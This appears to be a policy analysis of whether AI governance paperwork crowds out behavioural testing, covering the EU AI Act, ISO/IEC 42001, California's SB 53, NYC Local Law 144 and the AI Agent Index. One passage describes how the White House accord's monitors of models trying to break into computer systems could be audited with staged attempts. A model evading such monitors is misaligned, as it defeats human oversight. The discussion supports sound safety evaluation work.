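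Stricter auditing might even make means–ends decoupling worse. Wijen (2014) studied sustainability standards in "opaque fields", where outsiders struggle to see what companies do and to connect it with results. Rigid rules can make companies in these fields comply, but they also take away the freedom to adapt to local conditions, so closing the gap between policy and practice may widen the gap between means and ends. If the chatbot's auditor insisted on the same 200 questions every quarter, the company would comply perfectly, but its testers would have less time to investigate a strange new complaint. Wijen thinks standards can reduce this trade-off if they get companies to adopt the goal as their own, though that is hard to write into an audit checklist.

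Research on workplace safety offers a third account. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury and "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety. They argue that evidence of safety work takes the place of the safety of work because the latter is extremely hard to measure. They don't conclude that companies should stop doing safety work, since a company that did none couldn't convince anyone that it was doing enough, and might then be unable to carry on its business.

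Provan and Rae (2020) described how this looks in practice in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian safety inspectors. Rae listed three reasons for safety work: to demonstrate safety to outsiders, to show ourselves that we care, and to keep the management system running. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Rae said regulators put up with such documents, and often demand them, because inspectors can't watch the work itself. For example, even the employer of roadside crews who maintain water systems has to phone the supervisor to find out where they are, and the crew works differently once the supervisor arrives.

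The comparison with AI is inexact. An inspector can open the insurer's website at any hour and ask its chatbot many questions without telling anyone, but can't check a water crew that way. If documents replace evidence of safety mainly because behaviour is hard to observe, they should do so less for public chatbots than for AI used inside a company, such as a model that picks which claims to investigate for fraud. When customers accept a certificate for a public chatbot anyway, convenience is a more likely reason than difficulty of observation.

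### The case for regulating management

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that it is unrealistic for a regulator to avoid much of this by setting one test that every AI product must pass. A rule works by generalising, so it needs a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI tools include skin-cancer detectors, film recommenders and chatbots. One language model may serve many purposes, and its developer may change it next month. Developers also tend to know more about their own systems than a regulator does.

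Fixed rules can also miss the hazard. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still discriminate through postcodes, and the ban may keep developers from finding out.

Coglianese and Crum instead propose management-based regulation, which requires each company to identify what could go wrong with its own system, plan precautions, check whether they work and revise the plan. Regulators already use this approach for food safety, chemical plants and pollution, where facilities also differ too much for uniform rules. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower risks in some of these fields.

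Coglianese and Crum's proposal leaves room for both paperwork and testing. They write that a regulator could require red-teaming during training, or require a company to find out before launch whether its AI makes worse mistakes than the people it replaces. One of their examples is the self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on what she was. They suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. This is a good example of how a document could lead to a test, because an outsider can spot a gap in a written test plan. But it is a guess about what a reviewer would have noticed, and Coglianese and Crum qualify it with "perhaps".

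They make an exception for narrow products. A braking system that uses AI can reasonably face the same test as any other brake. The claims chatbot is closer to the brake than to a general-purpose language model, because it has one job and most of its answers are right or wrong. A regulator could write a common set of tricks that every claims chatbot must withstand, though each insurer would need its own set of correct answers. The argument from variety is therefore strongest for the companies that train large models and weaker for many of the businesses that buy certificates.

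Coglianese and Crum also concede that companies may "go through the motions" and write plans only for show. They propose continuing oversight, with auditors who have access to information about how the system was trained and how it operates. ISO/IEC 42001 includes planning, checking and an outside auditor, but no public authority that can reject a thin test plan, so their argument only partly supports voluntary certification. In the model, a rule raises both b_p and b_t if companies must plan and then prove that they checked, but only b_p if a plan is enough to comply.

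### How governance staff spend their time

Time sheets or budgets would help show which of these accounts fits AI companies, but no published survey appears to divide AI governance work between documentation and testing. OneTrust (2025), a compliance software vendor, reported a 37% rise in the time organisations spend managing AI risk, and Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) found that 90% of the organisations it surveyed had funded AI governance, but neither figure separates documentation from testing. IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that half of AI governance professionals belong to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, so they probably write more than they test. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) surveyed 113 security chiefs and found that 61% were aligning with the NIST framework and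 16% used red-teaming. That gap would appear whether documentation had displaced testing or testing had never begun.

The nearest evidence comes from outside AI. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that workplace safety professionals concentrate on administrative work, demonstrating safety to others and social activities. Their organisations make it hard for them to do anything about physical hazards, and they often can't say what a given task is meant to achieve. AI governance staff may well be in the same position, but that wouldn't show that documents took time from tests. Line managers' objectives also took priority over the safety professionals' advice, so less paperwork might not have helped them deal with hazards. An insurer with fewer forms to fill in might employ fewer compliance staff while its engineers tested as much as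 before.

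## Do laws and customers reward the documents or the test results?

Laws and customers largely determine what a company gains from documentation (b_p in the model above) and from testing (b_t). Most of the laws require some of both. But the strictest testing duties apply only to a few large developers or haven't taken effect yet, and New York City barely enforced its requirement to test hiring software. The main rules in December 2026 were as follows.

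| Rule | What a company must write | What it must test | Who checks | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Quality-management procedures and a technical file | Accuracy, robustness and security | Usually the company itself | Access to the EU market |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | A safety framework and model reports, if it follows the code of practice | The model, including with hostile inputs | The EU's AI Office | Access to the EU market, and a recognised way to show compliance |
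| Texas's AI law | Very little, for most private companies | Nothing | The attorney general | A defence, if it finds its own violation |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Largely what its own framework promises | State agencies | It avoids fines |
| White House accord | A roadmap and internal standards | Capabilities and alignment | An auditor the company hires | Goodwill, but no legal benefit |
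| New York City's Local Law 144 | A notice to applicants and a summary of the audit | Differences in selection rates between groups | An independent auditor, then the city | Permission to use the hiring tool |

### The EU's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mostly from a list of uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The claims chatbot is probably not on the list, so the insurer mainly has to make sure policyholders know they are talking to a machine. But if the insurer also builds a model that sets life-insurance premiums, that model is high-risk, and the insurer is its "provider", the company responsible for the system's design.

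Article 17 of the Act requires the insurer to have a written quality-management system, including procedures for testing the model before, during and after development. Article 11 requires a technical file with test logs and signed, dated test reports. Article 9 requires tests before the model goes into use, against measures and thresholds the insurer set in advance. Under Article 15, the model must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its instructions must state how accurate it is.

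The insurer's staff would have to run the model to write that file honestly. The Act therefore requires more testing than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company exclude the verification control if it justifies doing so. But the Act gives no figure for "appropriate", so the insurer can still largely choose its own pass mark.

The insurer also checks its own quality-management system and technical file against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the model into use. No outsider has to see the test reports before then, but regulators can ask for them later and can fine the insurer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

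Some other systems, such as many medical devices that use AI, must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. The notified body examines the technical file and, if it isn't satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, has to run adequate tests itself. This gives manufacturers a much stronger incentive to test well than a certification audit does, because poor tests can delay the product's sale.

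Dhiman reports that many scholars think the Act relies too heavily on procedure and too little on continuing assessment of what systems do. Self-assessment gives them a good argument, because an insurer that sets weak thresholds and passes them may face no challenge until something goes wrong. But the Act plainly requires tests, so the critics' point is about who checks them.

None of these duties applies yet. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties for listed uses, such as life-insurance pricing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Dhiman describes the timing of the duties as volatile, though the kinds of duties are stable, so a company that put off its testing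 in the hope of another delay might be taking a reasonable gamble.

### Why the management standard came first

If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the Act's requirements covered by that standard, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" applies once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

So far, one AI standard, EN 18286, has legal effect. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes it as setting requirements for the quality-management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. They adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates its legal effect to 14 October. European Parliament Research found that the other standards were still in development that month.

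A company can therefore get legal certainty about its management system now, but has to work out for itself how much accuracy or robustness is enough. In the model's terms, b_p has gone up first. A compliance manager with money to spend this year could reasonably spend it on EN 18286, because the result is more predictable.

This probably matters less than it seems. The presumption covers only the requirements in EN 18286, so the insurer would still have to do the tests required under Articles 9 and 15. A good quality-management system also has to set out who tests what, and when. If the testing standards arrive well before December 2027, the gap will have changed the order of companies' work more than the amount. The main danger is that the standards are late again and companies have to rush their tests after finishing their procedures.

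ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide this presumption. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the ISO standard was not fully aligned with the Act. According to the AIQI Consortium, this is because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's practices, while the Act focuses on individual AI systems and product safety. The insurer could hold a certificate for its claims department and still have a premium model that breaks the law.

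CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 doesn't change this, because a European standard becomes harmonised only when the EU cites it. A certified company can save money by reusing its risk register and procedures for the Act, but a regulator who wants the premium model's test reports won't accept the certificate instead.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the claims chatbot. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office could begin to enforce them in August 2026.

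The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can comply. The developer writes a safety and security framework, identifies the serious risks, evaluates the model for them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model. Under the code, the developer should generally involve independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when it has looked for qualified ones and found none.

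*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, interprets Commitment 8 of the code, which requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A developer could do much of this with an organisation chart, but Commitment 8 also requires it to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

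The requirement for resources is unusual among management rules. It bears directly on crowding out because, when the same engineers write the framework and run the evaluations, a regulator can ask whether they have enough time and computing power for both. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can also ask about resources, but the organisation has more say in what those resources are for.

Developers who sign the code get less legal protection than a harmonised standard would give them. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but that only those standards bring a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested such standards for general-purpose models. So developers get a weaker legal reward for following the EU's most explicit testing rules than for following EN 18286, although they risk a fine if they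 ignore the testing rules.

The Commission has also begun to take an interest in how models behave. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), Uuk reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A framework alone is less likely to satisfy a regulator that already knows of an incident the framework failed to prevent.

### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

The clearest way for a law to reward documentation is a safe harbour, which gives a company a defence, or a presumption that it took due care, if it follows a named framework. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, recognised the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for such a defence, but the company also had to have discovered and cured the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, as Dhiman notes, ending the original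 defence.

Texas's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and has a looser version. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or somebody else who believes that a violation occurred
- through testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

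A company that finds a violation through testing can therefore use the defence without following a framework, but one that finds it through an internal review must also follow a framework. If the company follows the NIST profile, a review by its own staff has the same legal standing as a red-team exercise. Reviews are usually cheaper and leave a tidier record, which could tempt a company to review more and test less. But a review supports the defence only if it finds the violation, and a review that never examines the system's behaviour may well miss it.

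The Texas defence also matters little to most companies, because the law mainly forbids deliberate harm, such as building an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or incite self-harm. A company that carelessly let its chatbot promise cover for a flooded kitchen would not normally break the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give companies 60 days to fix a violation. Few companies are likely to cut their testing to gain a defence they are so unlikely to need.

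### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

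According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they have most of the technical expertise. The law also gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

SB 53 lets the state enforce the promises in a developer's documents. If a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks the law. This is an advantage over a voluntary framework, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. "We test each model with outside experts before release" creates more ways to break the law than "we assess risks as appropriate". The law requires the framework to address certain topics, but the developer largely decides how much testing to promise.

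The law doesn't require an outside audit, so verification depends heavily on what the state can do with the disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Until it does, officials may see that a summary is missing or vague, but will have more trouble telling whether the tests behind it were any good.

### What the White House auditors will examine

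On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which includes the developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

The accord has four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to stop the models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently, and a board committee oversees all of this.

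In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) sets out the deadlines that came in December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditor therefore starts up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

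Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the passage that has the outside auditor assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This describes an audit of controls rather than behaviour, but controls can be audited in two very different ways.

Suppose one of the companies has a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever a model tries to break into another computer system. An auditor could confirm that the monitor ran every day in November, that a named person read the alarms and that staff closed every case. Or the auditor could stage 100 break-in attempts and count the alarms. If the monitor caught all 100, we could be 95% confident that it misses less than about 3% of attempts of that kind, because a monitor that misses 3% would catch all 100 only about 5% of the time. If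 the auditor staged 20 attempts and the monitor caught them all, the limit would be about 14%.

Either exercise would fit the accord's wording, but only the second does much to test whether the monitor works. Somebody would still have to test the model to find out how often it tries to break in when nobody has staged anything.

A lot depends on whom the companies hire and what access they give. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. This work looks likely to cover behaviour as well as controls. But another signatory could meet the same commitment by hiring a firm that only samples records.

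Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, makes a similar complaint in *Schellman CEO* (2026). The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could comply through assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does omit all three points.

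Professional model evaluators have asked for more. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for outsiders to assess the systems themselves as well as the companies' training, deployment and safeguards. It also says evaluators shouldn't accept payment that depends on their findings or have other significant business with the company. The condition on other business would prevent many large consultancies from evaluating companies they already have contracts with.

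Neither the letter nor *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, treats examining company practices as a poor substitute for testing. The proposal recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation as well as individual systems, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. It also proposes graded assurance levels, which set out what auditors can and can't conclude from each kind of audit. If the six companies adopted something like this, a reader could at least tell an audit of November's alarm records from one in which somebody attacked the monitor to test it.

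### New York's compulsory test

New York City made a test compulsory, as critics of documentation often ask. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool, but the law requires very little other paperwork.

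The test compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". Suppose our insurer uses a tool to choose which applicants to interview for a claims job. The tool selects 100 of 400 men (25%) and 60 of 300 women (20%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

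However, Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well face a discrimination claim under other laws. The test also doesn't measure whether the tool is good at picking claims handlers, so a tool that chose applicants at random would usually do very well.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, to see how many complied. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

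The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, perhaps partly because employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

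The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mostly on complaints, and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters didn't reach the right department.

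Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well. Applicants rejected by a tool usually see only an email. To complain about a missing audit, they would need to know that the employer used a tool, that the law covered it and that the audit should have been on the website.

The New York case gives little support to either side of the argument about crowding out. A legal duty to test isn't enough to get many published tests when employers decide whether the duty applies to them and hardly anyone checks. But the law also required so little documentation that paperwork can't have crowded out much testing. In the model, b_t stayed low because an employer that skipped the audit risked little. Cutting the paperwork in other AI laws wouldn't solve that problem.

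### What customers ask for

Some of the most explicit demands for tests come from public buyers. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that can't access a supplier's code or data has to test the system another way, such as by sending it questions and observing its answers, or by giving the supplier test cases and getting the results back.

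Public buyers in Europe can use model contract clauses, updated in 2025 with the European Commission's support, that follow the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A supplier that signs the full version has to test the system before delivery, hand over technical documentation, and cooperate if the buyer wants an audit. The clauses are optional, so they show what a careful public buyer might ask for, not what most do.

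Other buyers rely more on frameworks and certificates. Dhiman finds that US procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as a baseline. Microsoft has asked some suppliers of AI systems for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its supplier vetting programme. A certificate suits a company with thousands of suppliers because a clerk can check it in a minute, whereas someone has to read and understand a test report.

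The effect on testing depends on how the buyer uses the certificate. Suppose the insurer invites bids for its chatbot and rejects any developer without a certificate. A developer that already has one gains almost nothing from further documentation, so its b_p is close to zero. If the insurer then scores the remaining bids partly on test results, developers have a strong reason to test well. But if it scores them on price alone, b_t is close to zero too, and developers have a reason to neglect tests because the one that spent most on testing is likely to lose.

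Desai advises executives choosing an AI supplier to find out who assessed it, how qualified the assessors were, and which safeguards their work covered or excluded. She also describes a new product that combines a SOC 2 report with technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retests. American accountants have long issued SOC 2 reports on how technology suppliers protect their customers' data. Their professional body, the AICPA, is offering the new product with AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1.

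That product's designers evidently expect some customers to want test results as well as a report on controls, but it's less clear how many do. A large sample of completed questionnaires or winning bids would show whether buyers stop asking about tests once they have seen a certificate, but nobody appears to have published one.

The insurer could do what the US government told its agencies to do and send each bidder the same 200 questions about the insurer's policies, including some meant to trick the chatbot. An experienced claims handler could write the questions and mark the answers in perhaps a week. The certificate could still save the insurer from asking every bidder who is responsible for risk.

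## What do adoption figures show about certificates and tests?

AI policies and standards spread quickly among companies in 2025, but the published figures don't show whether companies tested their AI any less as a result. Surveys mostly cover policies, and the best public data on tests include only what developers chose to publish.

### Policies and the people in charge of them

Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, but not China, in 2024 and 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 36% of organisations in the 2025 survey named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI, and 33% named the NIST AI RMF. The most common answer was the EU's general data-protection law, at 60%. The survey first offered the two AI standards as answers in 2025, so it can't show whether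 their influence is growing.

Being influenced by a standard requires much less than being certified to it. The insurer with the claims chatbot could truthfully name ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence if its compliance manager had borrowed the layout of a risk register from it. Respondents could give several answers, so the insurer could also name the NIST framework. We could not tell from either answer how much the insurer tests.

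The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. Responsibility for AI governance also moved. The share of organisations that gave it mainly to data, analytics or engineering staff fell from 27% to 21%, while the share that gave it mainly to risk and compliance staff or to dedicated AI governance staff rose from 27% to 36%. (Stanford HAI's summary has governance roles growing by 17%. The chart has dedicated roles rising from 14% to 17% of organisations, so the 17% seems to be the new share.)

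If documentation were crowding out testing, we might expect a shift like this from people who can run a model to people who mostly write about it. But 71% of organisations reported actively mitigating inaccuracy in 2025, up from 55%. Some of that increase probably involved testing, since a company has to measure its error rate to know whether its mitigation works, but some of it may have been only added disclaimers. By contrast, the share of organisations working to reduce unfairness fell from 29% to 22%, although the share that considered it a relevant risk fell only from 34% to 30%.

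In the same survey, 48% of organisations named a lack of budget or other resources as an obstacle to responsible AI, up from 45%. When money is short, documents and tests are more likely to compete for it, which would make γ positive in the model above. Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. But the question covered specialist staff, technical systems and legal services together, so we can't tell how much of that money was for testing.

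### How many certificates are there?

ISO surveys the number of certificates for 16 of its management-system standards. For 2024, ISO (2025) counted about 1.47 million certificates for quality management (ISO 9001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The survey doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001. ISO may have left it out because it was just a year old at the end of 2024. Rarity alone wouldn't explain the omission, since the survey includes a standard with only 26 certificates. No other public count appears to exist, so nobody outside the certification business can say what share of AI companies has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

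Even a good count of certificates would need careful reading, because one certificate can cover several products. In November 2024 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced accredited certification for four AI services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models, and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Those two services would need quite different tests, but all four services would count as one, the same as an insurer that certified a single department with a single chatbot.

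Some companies also tell customers that the certificate means more than it does. The German business-software company SAP (2025) announced that its new ISO 42001 certification "means customers get responsible AI systems", and gave its assistant Joule as an example. The announcement does not label the product as certified, which the certification rules forbid, but a busy buyer could easily miss the difference. This is weak evidence that customers accept certificates in place of results, because it shows only what a seller hopes they will accept.

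### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The most useful public data on both standards and tests for the same products are about AI agents. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip or updating a customer database. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents, with 45 fields of information for each.

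To be selected from the 95 candidates, an agent had to be able to plan, use tools and change things outside the conversation. It also had to be publicly available, suitable for general tasks, and either popular or made by an important company. Of the 30 selected, 12 are chat applications with tools, five operate a web browser or a device, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work.

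Staufer and colleagues used only public information as of 31 December 2025 and ran no tests. Where they found nothing, they wrote "None found", which they distinguish from a confirmed "None". They sent the companies draft entries and gave them four weeks to make corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. This makes "None found" slightly stronger evidence of missing tests, because a company with a good test report could easily have pointed to it, though a busy company may have ignored the email.

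Only five of the 30 agents have no documented compliance standard. The standards documented for the other 25 include SOC 2, ISO 27001, FedRAMP (the US government's scheme for approving cloud services) and ISO/IEC 42001. Of these four, only ISO/IEC 42001 is specific to AI management, so most of the 25 may have no AI management certificate. Fifteen agents have an AI safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and ten have no documented framework.

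There is much less public information about tests. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party tests only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use each have their own system card, a published report on the agent that usually includes safety test results. According to the *Further Details* page of the index's website, 13 of the 30 agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only these four.

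Staufer and colleagues found that frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish behavioural tests that cover misuse and dangerous autonomy, while enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, for example, covers attempts to get round its safety training, invented answers, fairness, and help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. HubSpot has a SOC 2 report for its Breeze agents and documents compliance with privacy laws. An outside firm also tried to break into the product, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

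Most of the enterprise platforms build on models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have already tested, so the platforms may not have written policies instead of testing. Testing the model isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions, but the platform can't know in advance what each customer will build.

Suppose our insurer builds its claims chatbot on one of these platforms. The platform company doesn't know the insurer's policies, and the insurer can't inspect the language model. Each might reasonably expect the other to do the testing, so neither does. This could happen even if nobody had written a compliance policy, so documentation wouldn't have crowded out the tests.

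### Do agents with a compliance standard have fewer published tests?

Of the 30 agents, 25 have a documented standard and 25 have no published internal results, so at least 20 have a standard but no published results (25 + 25 − 30 = 20). To tell whether documentation is linked to the lack of published results, we need to compare the agents that have a standard with those that have none, and there are only five without one.

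Four of the five come from Chinese companies, which Staufer and colleagues caution may comply with standards without saying so publicly. The fifth is IBM's *watsonx Orchestrate*, whose page in the AI Agent Index has "None found" under both standards and tests. Outside China, 24 of the 25 agents have a documented standard, so IBM's is the only one left to compare them with.

The direction of the comparison also depends on a single agent. Five agents have published internal results, presumably including the four with their own system cards, and those four all have a documented standard. If the fifth has one too, 5 of the 25 agents with a standard (20%) have published results, and none of the 5 without one have. If it doesn't, the figures are 4 of 25 (16%) and 1 of 5 (20%).

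Individual entries are more informative than the totals. ISO/IEC 42001 appears on the index's pages for *Claude Code*, SAP's *Joule Agents* and Microsoft's *Copilot Agents*. Other companies rely on security and privacy standards, according to the pages for Salesforce's *Agentforce* and *Glean Agents*, from the workplace search company Glean. ServiceNow's *AI Agents* page cites a company-wide list of standards. Six of the entries compare as follows.

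| Agent | Standards listed | Internal safety results | Third-party tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and others | Published | Published |
| Joule Agents (SAP) | ISO/IEC 42001 | None found | None found |
| Agentforce (Salesforce) | ISO 27001, SOC 2, FedRAMP High and others | None found | None found |
| Glean Agents (Glean) | ISO 27001, SOC 2 and privacy laws | None found | None found |
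| AI Agents (ServiceNow) | Company-wide list | None found | None found |
| watsonx Orchestrate (IBM) | None found | None found | None found |

Anthropic and SAP both list ISO/IEC 42001. However, Claude Code is the only agent in the index with information in all eight safety fields, while SAP has no published tests of Joule Agents. A buyer can therefore infer almost nothing from the certificate about whether test results are available. IBM's entry is weak evidence against crowding out, because IBM has neither a documented standard for the product nor published tests.

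The way Staufer and colleagues counted makes the gap look larger, because a company can get credit for a certificate that hardly concerns its agent but not for a test that is partly relevant to it. ServiceNow's company-wide list seems to count as a documented standard for its agent. A test of the underlying language model counts as a test of the agent only if the developer relates it to the agent's use, and a general compliance audit doesn't count as third-party testing. These rules are sensible for anyone who wants to know how an agent behaves.

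Google's products suggest that the market matters more than the certificate. Google published a system card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but the index's *Gemini Enterprise* page lists "None found" for both kinds of test. Both products are Google's, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. Perhaps Google's business customers ask for things other than these tests, or Google considers a browser-operating agent more dangerous. This is only one pair of products, but researchers could make the same comparison within Microsoft or OpenAI.

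Glean's entry also shows that a company without published safety tests may still run tests. Glean reports that its system scored 94% on "task completeness", though Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell exactly what this measures. Nine of the 30 agents have published capability scores, which help to sell a product. A company may publish only those scores because customers ask about capability, regardless of its compliance work.

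### A misleading comparison with the year before

In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), 19.4% of agents had a published safety policy and fewer than 10% had reports of outside safety evaluations. A year later, half had a safety framework and 10% had documented third-party tests. The share of agents with a policy appears to have more than doubled, while the share with outside testing hardly changed.

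The two groups of agents are too different for this comparison. The first edition covered 67 agents, including a number from university research groups, which have less reason to write a corporate safety policy. The second covered 30 prominent products. Staufer and colleagues also rewrote most of the fields and kept only nine unchanged. Even if the agents and fields had been the same, the figures wouldn't show a fall in outside testing, so a supporter of the crowding-out account would still have to show that it should have risen.

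### Tests that developers don't publish

The companies that train language models also run more tests than they publish in comparable form. Stanford HAI tabulated which benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, the developers of seven leading models from 2025 reported. The developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine benchmarks of general capability, such as mathematics and programming, but only five of 63 on nine benchmarks of safety and responsibility. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of the safety and responsibility benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 is the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists attempts to get round its safety training.

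Stanford HAI warns that the empty cells don't necessarily mean developers ignore safety. Developers run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, but rarely report them on shared benchmarks. Some of the gap also exists because safety tests depend more on context than mathematics tests do. A fairness test for a hiring tool, for example, may make no sense in a hospital. The table therefore measures how easily outsiders can compare models, and a developer could report many of its own safety tests in a long system card and still have an empty column.

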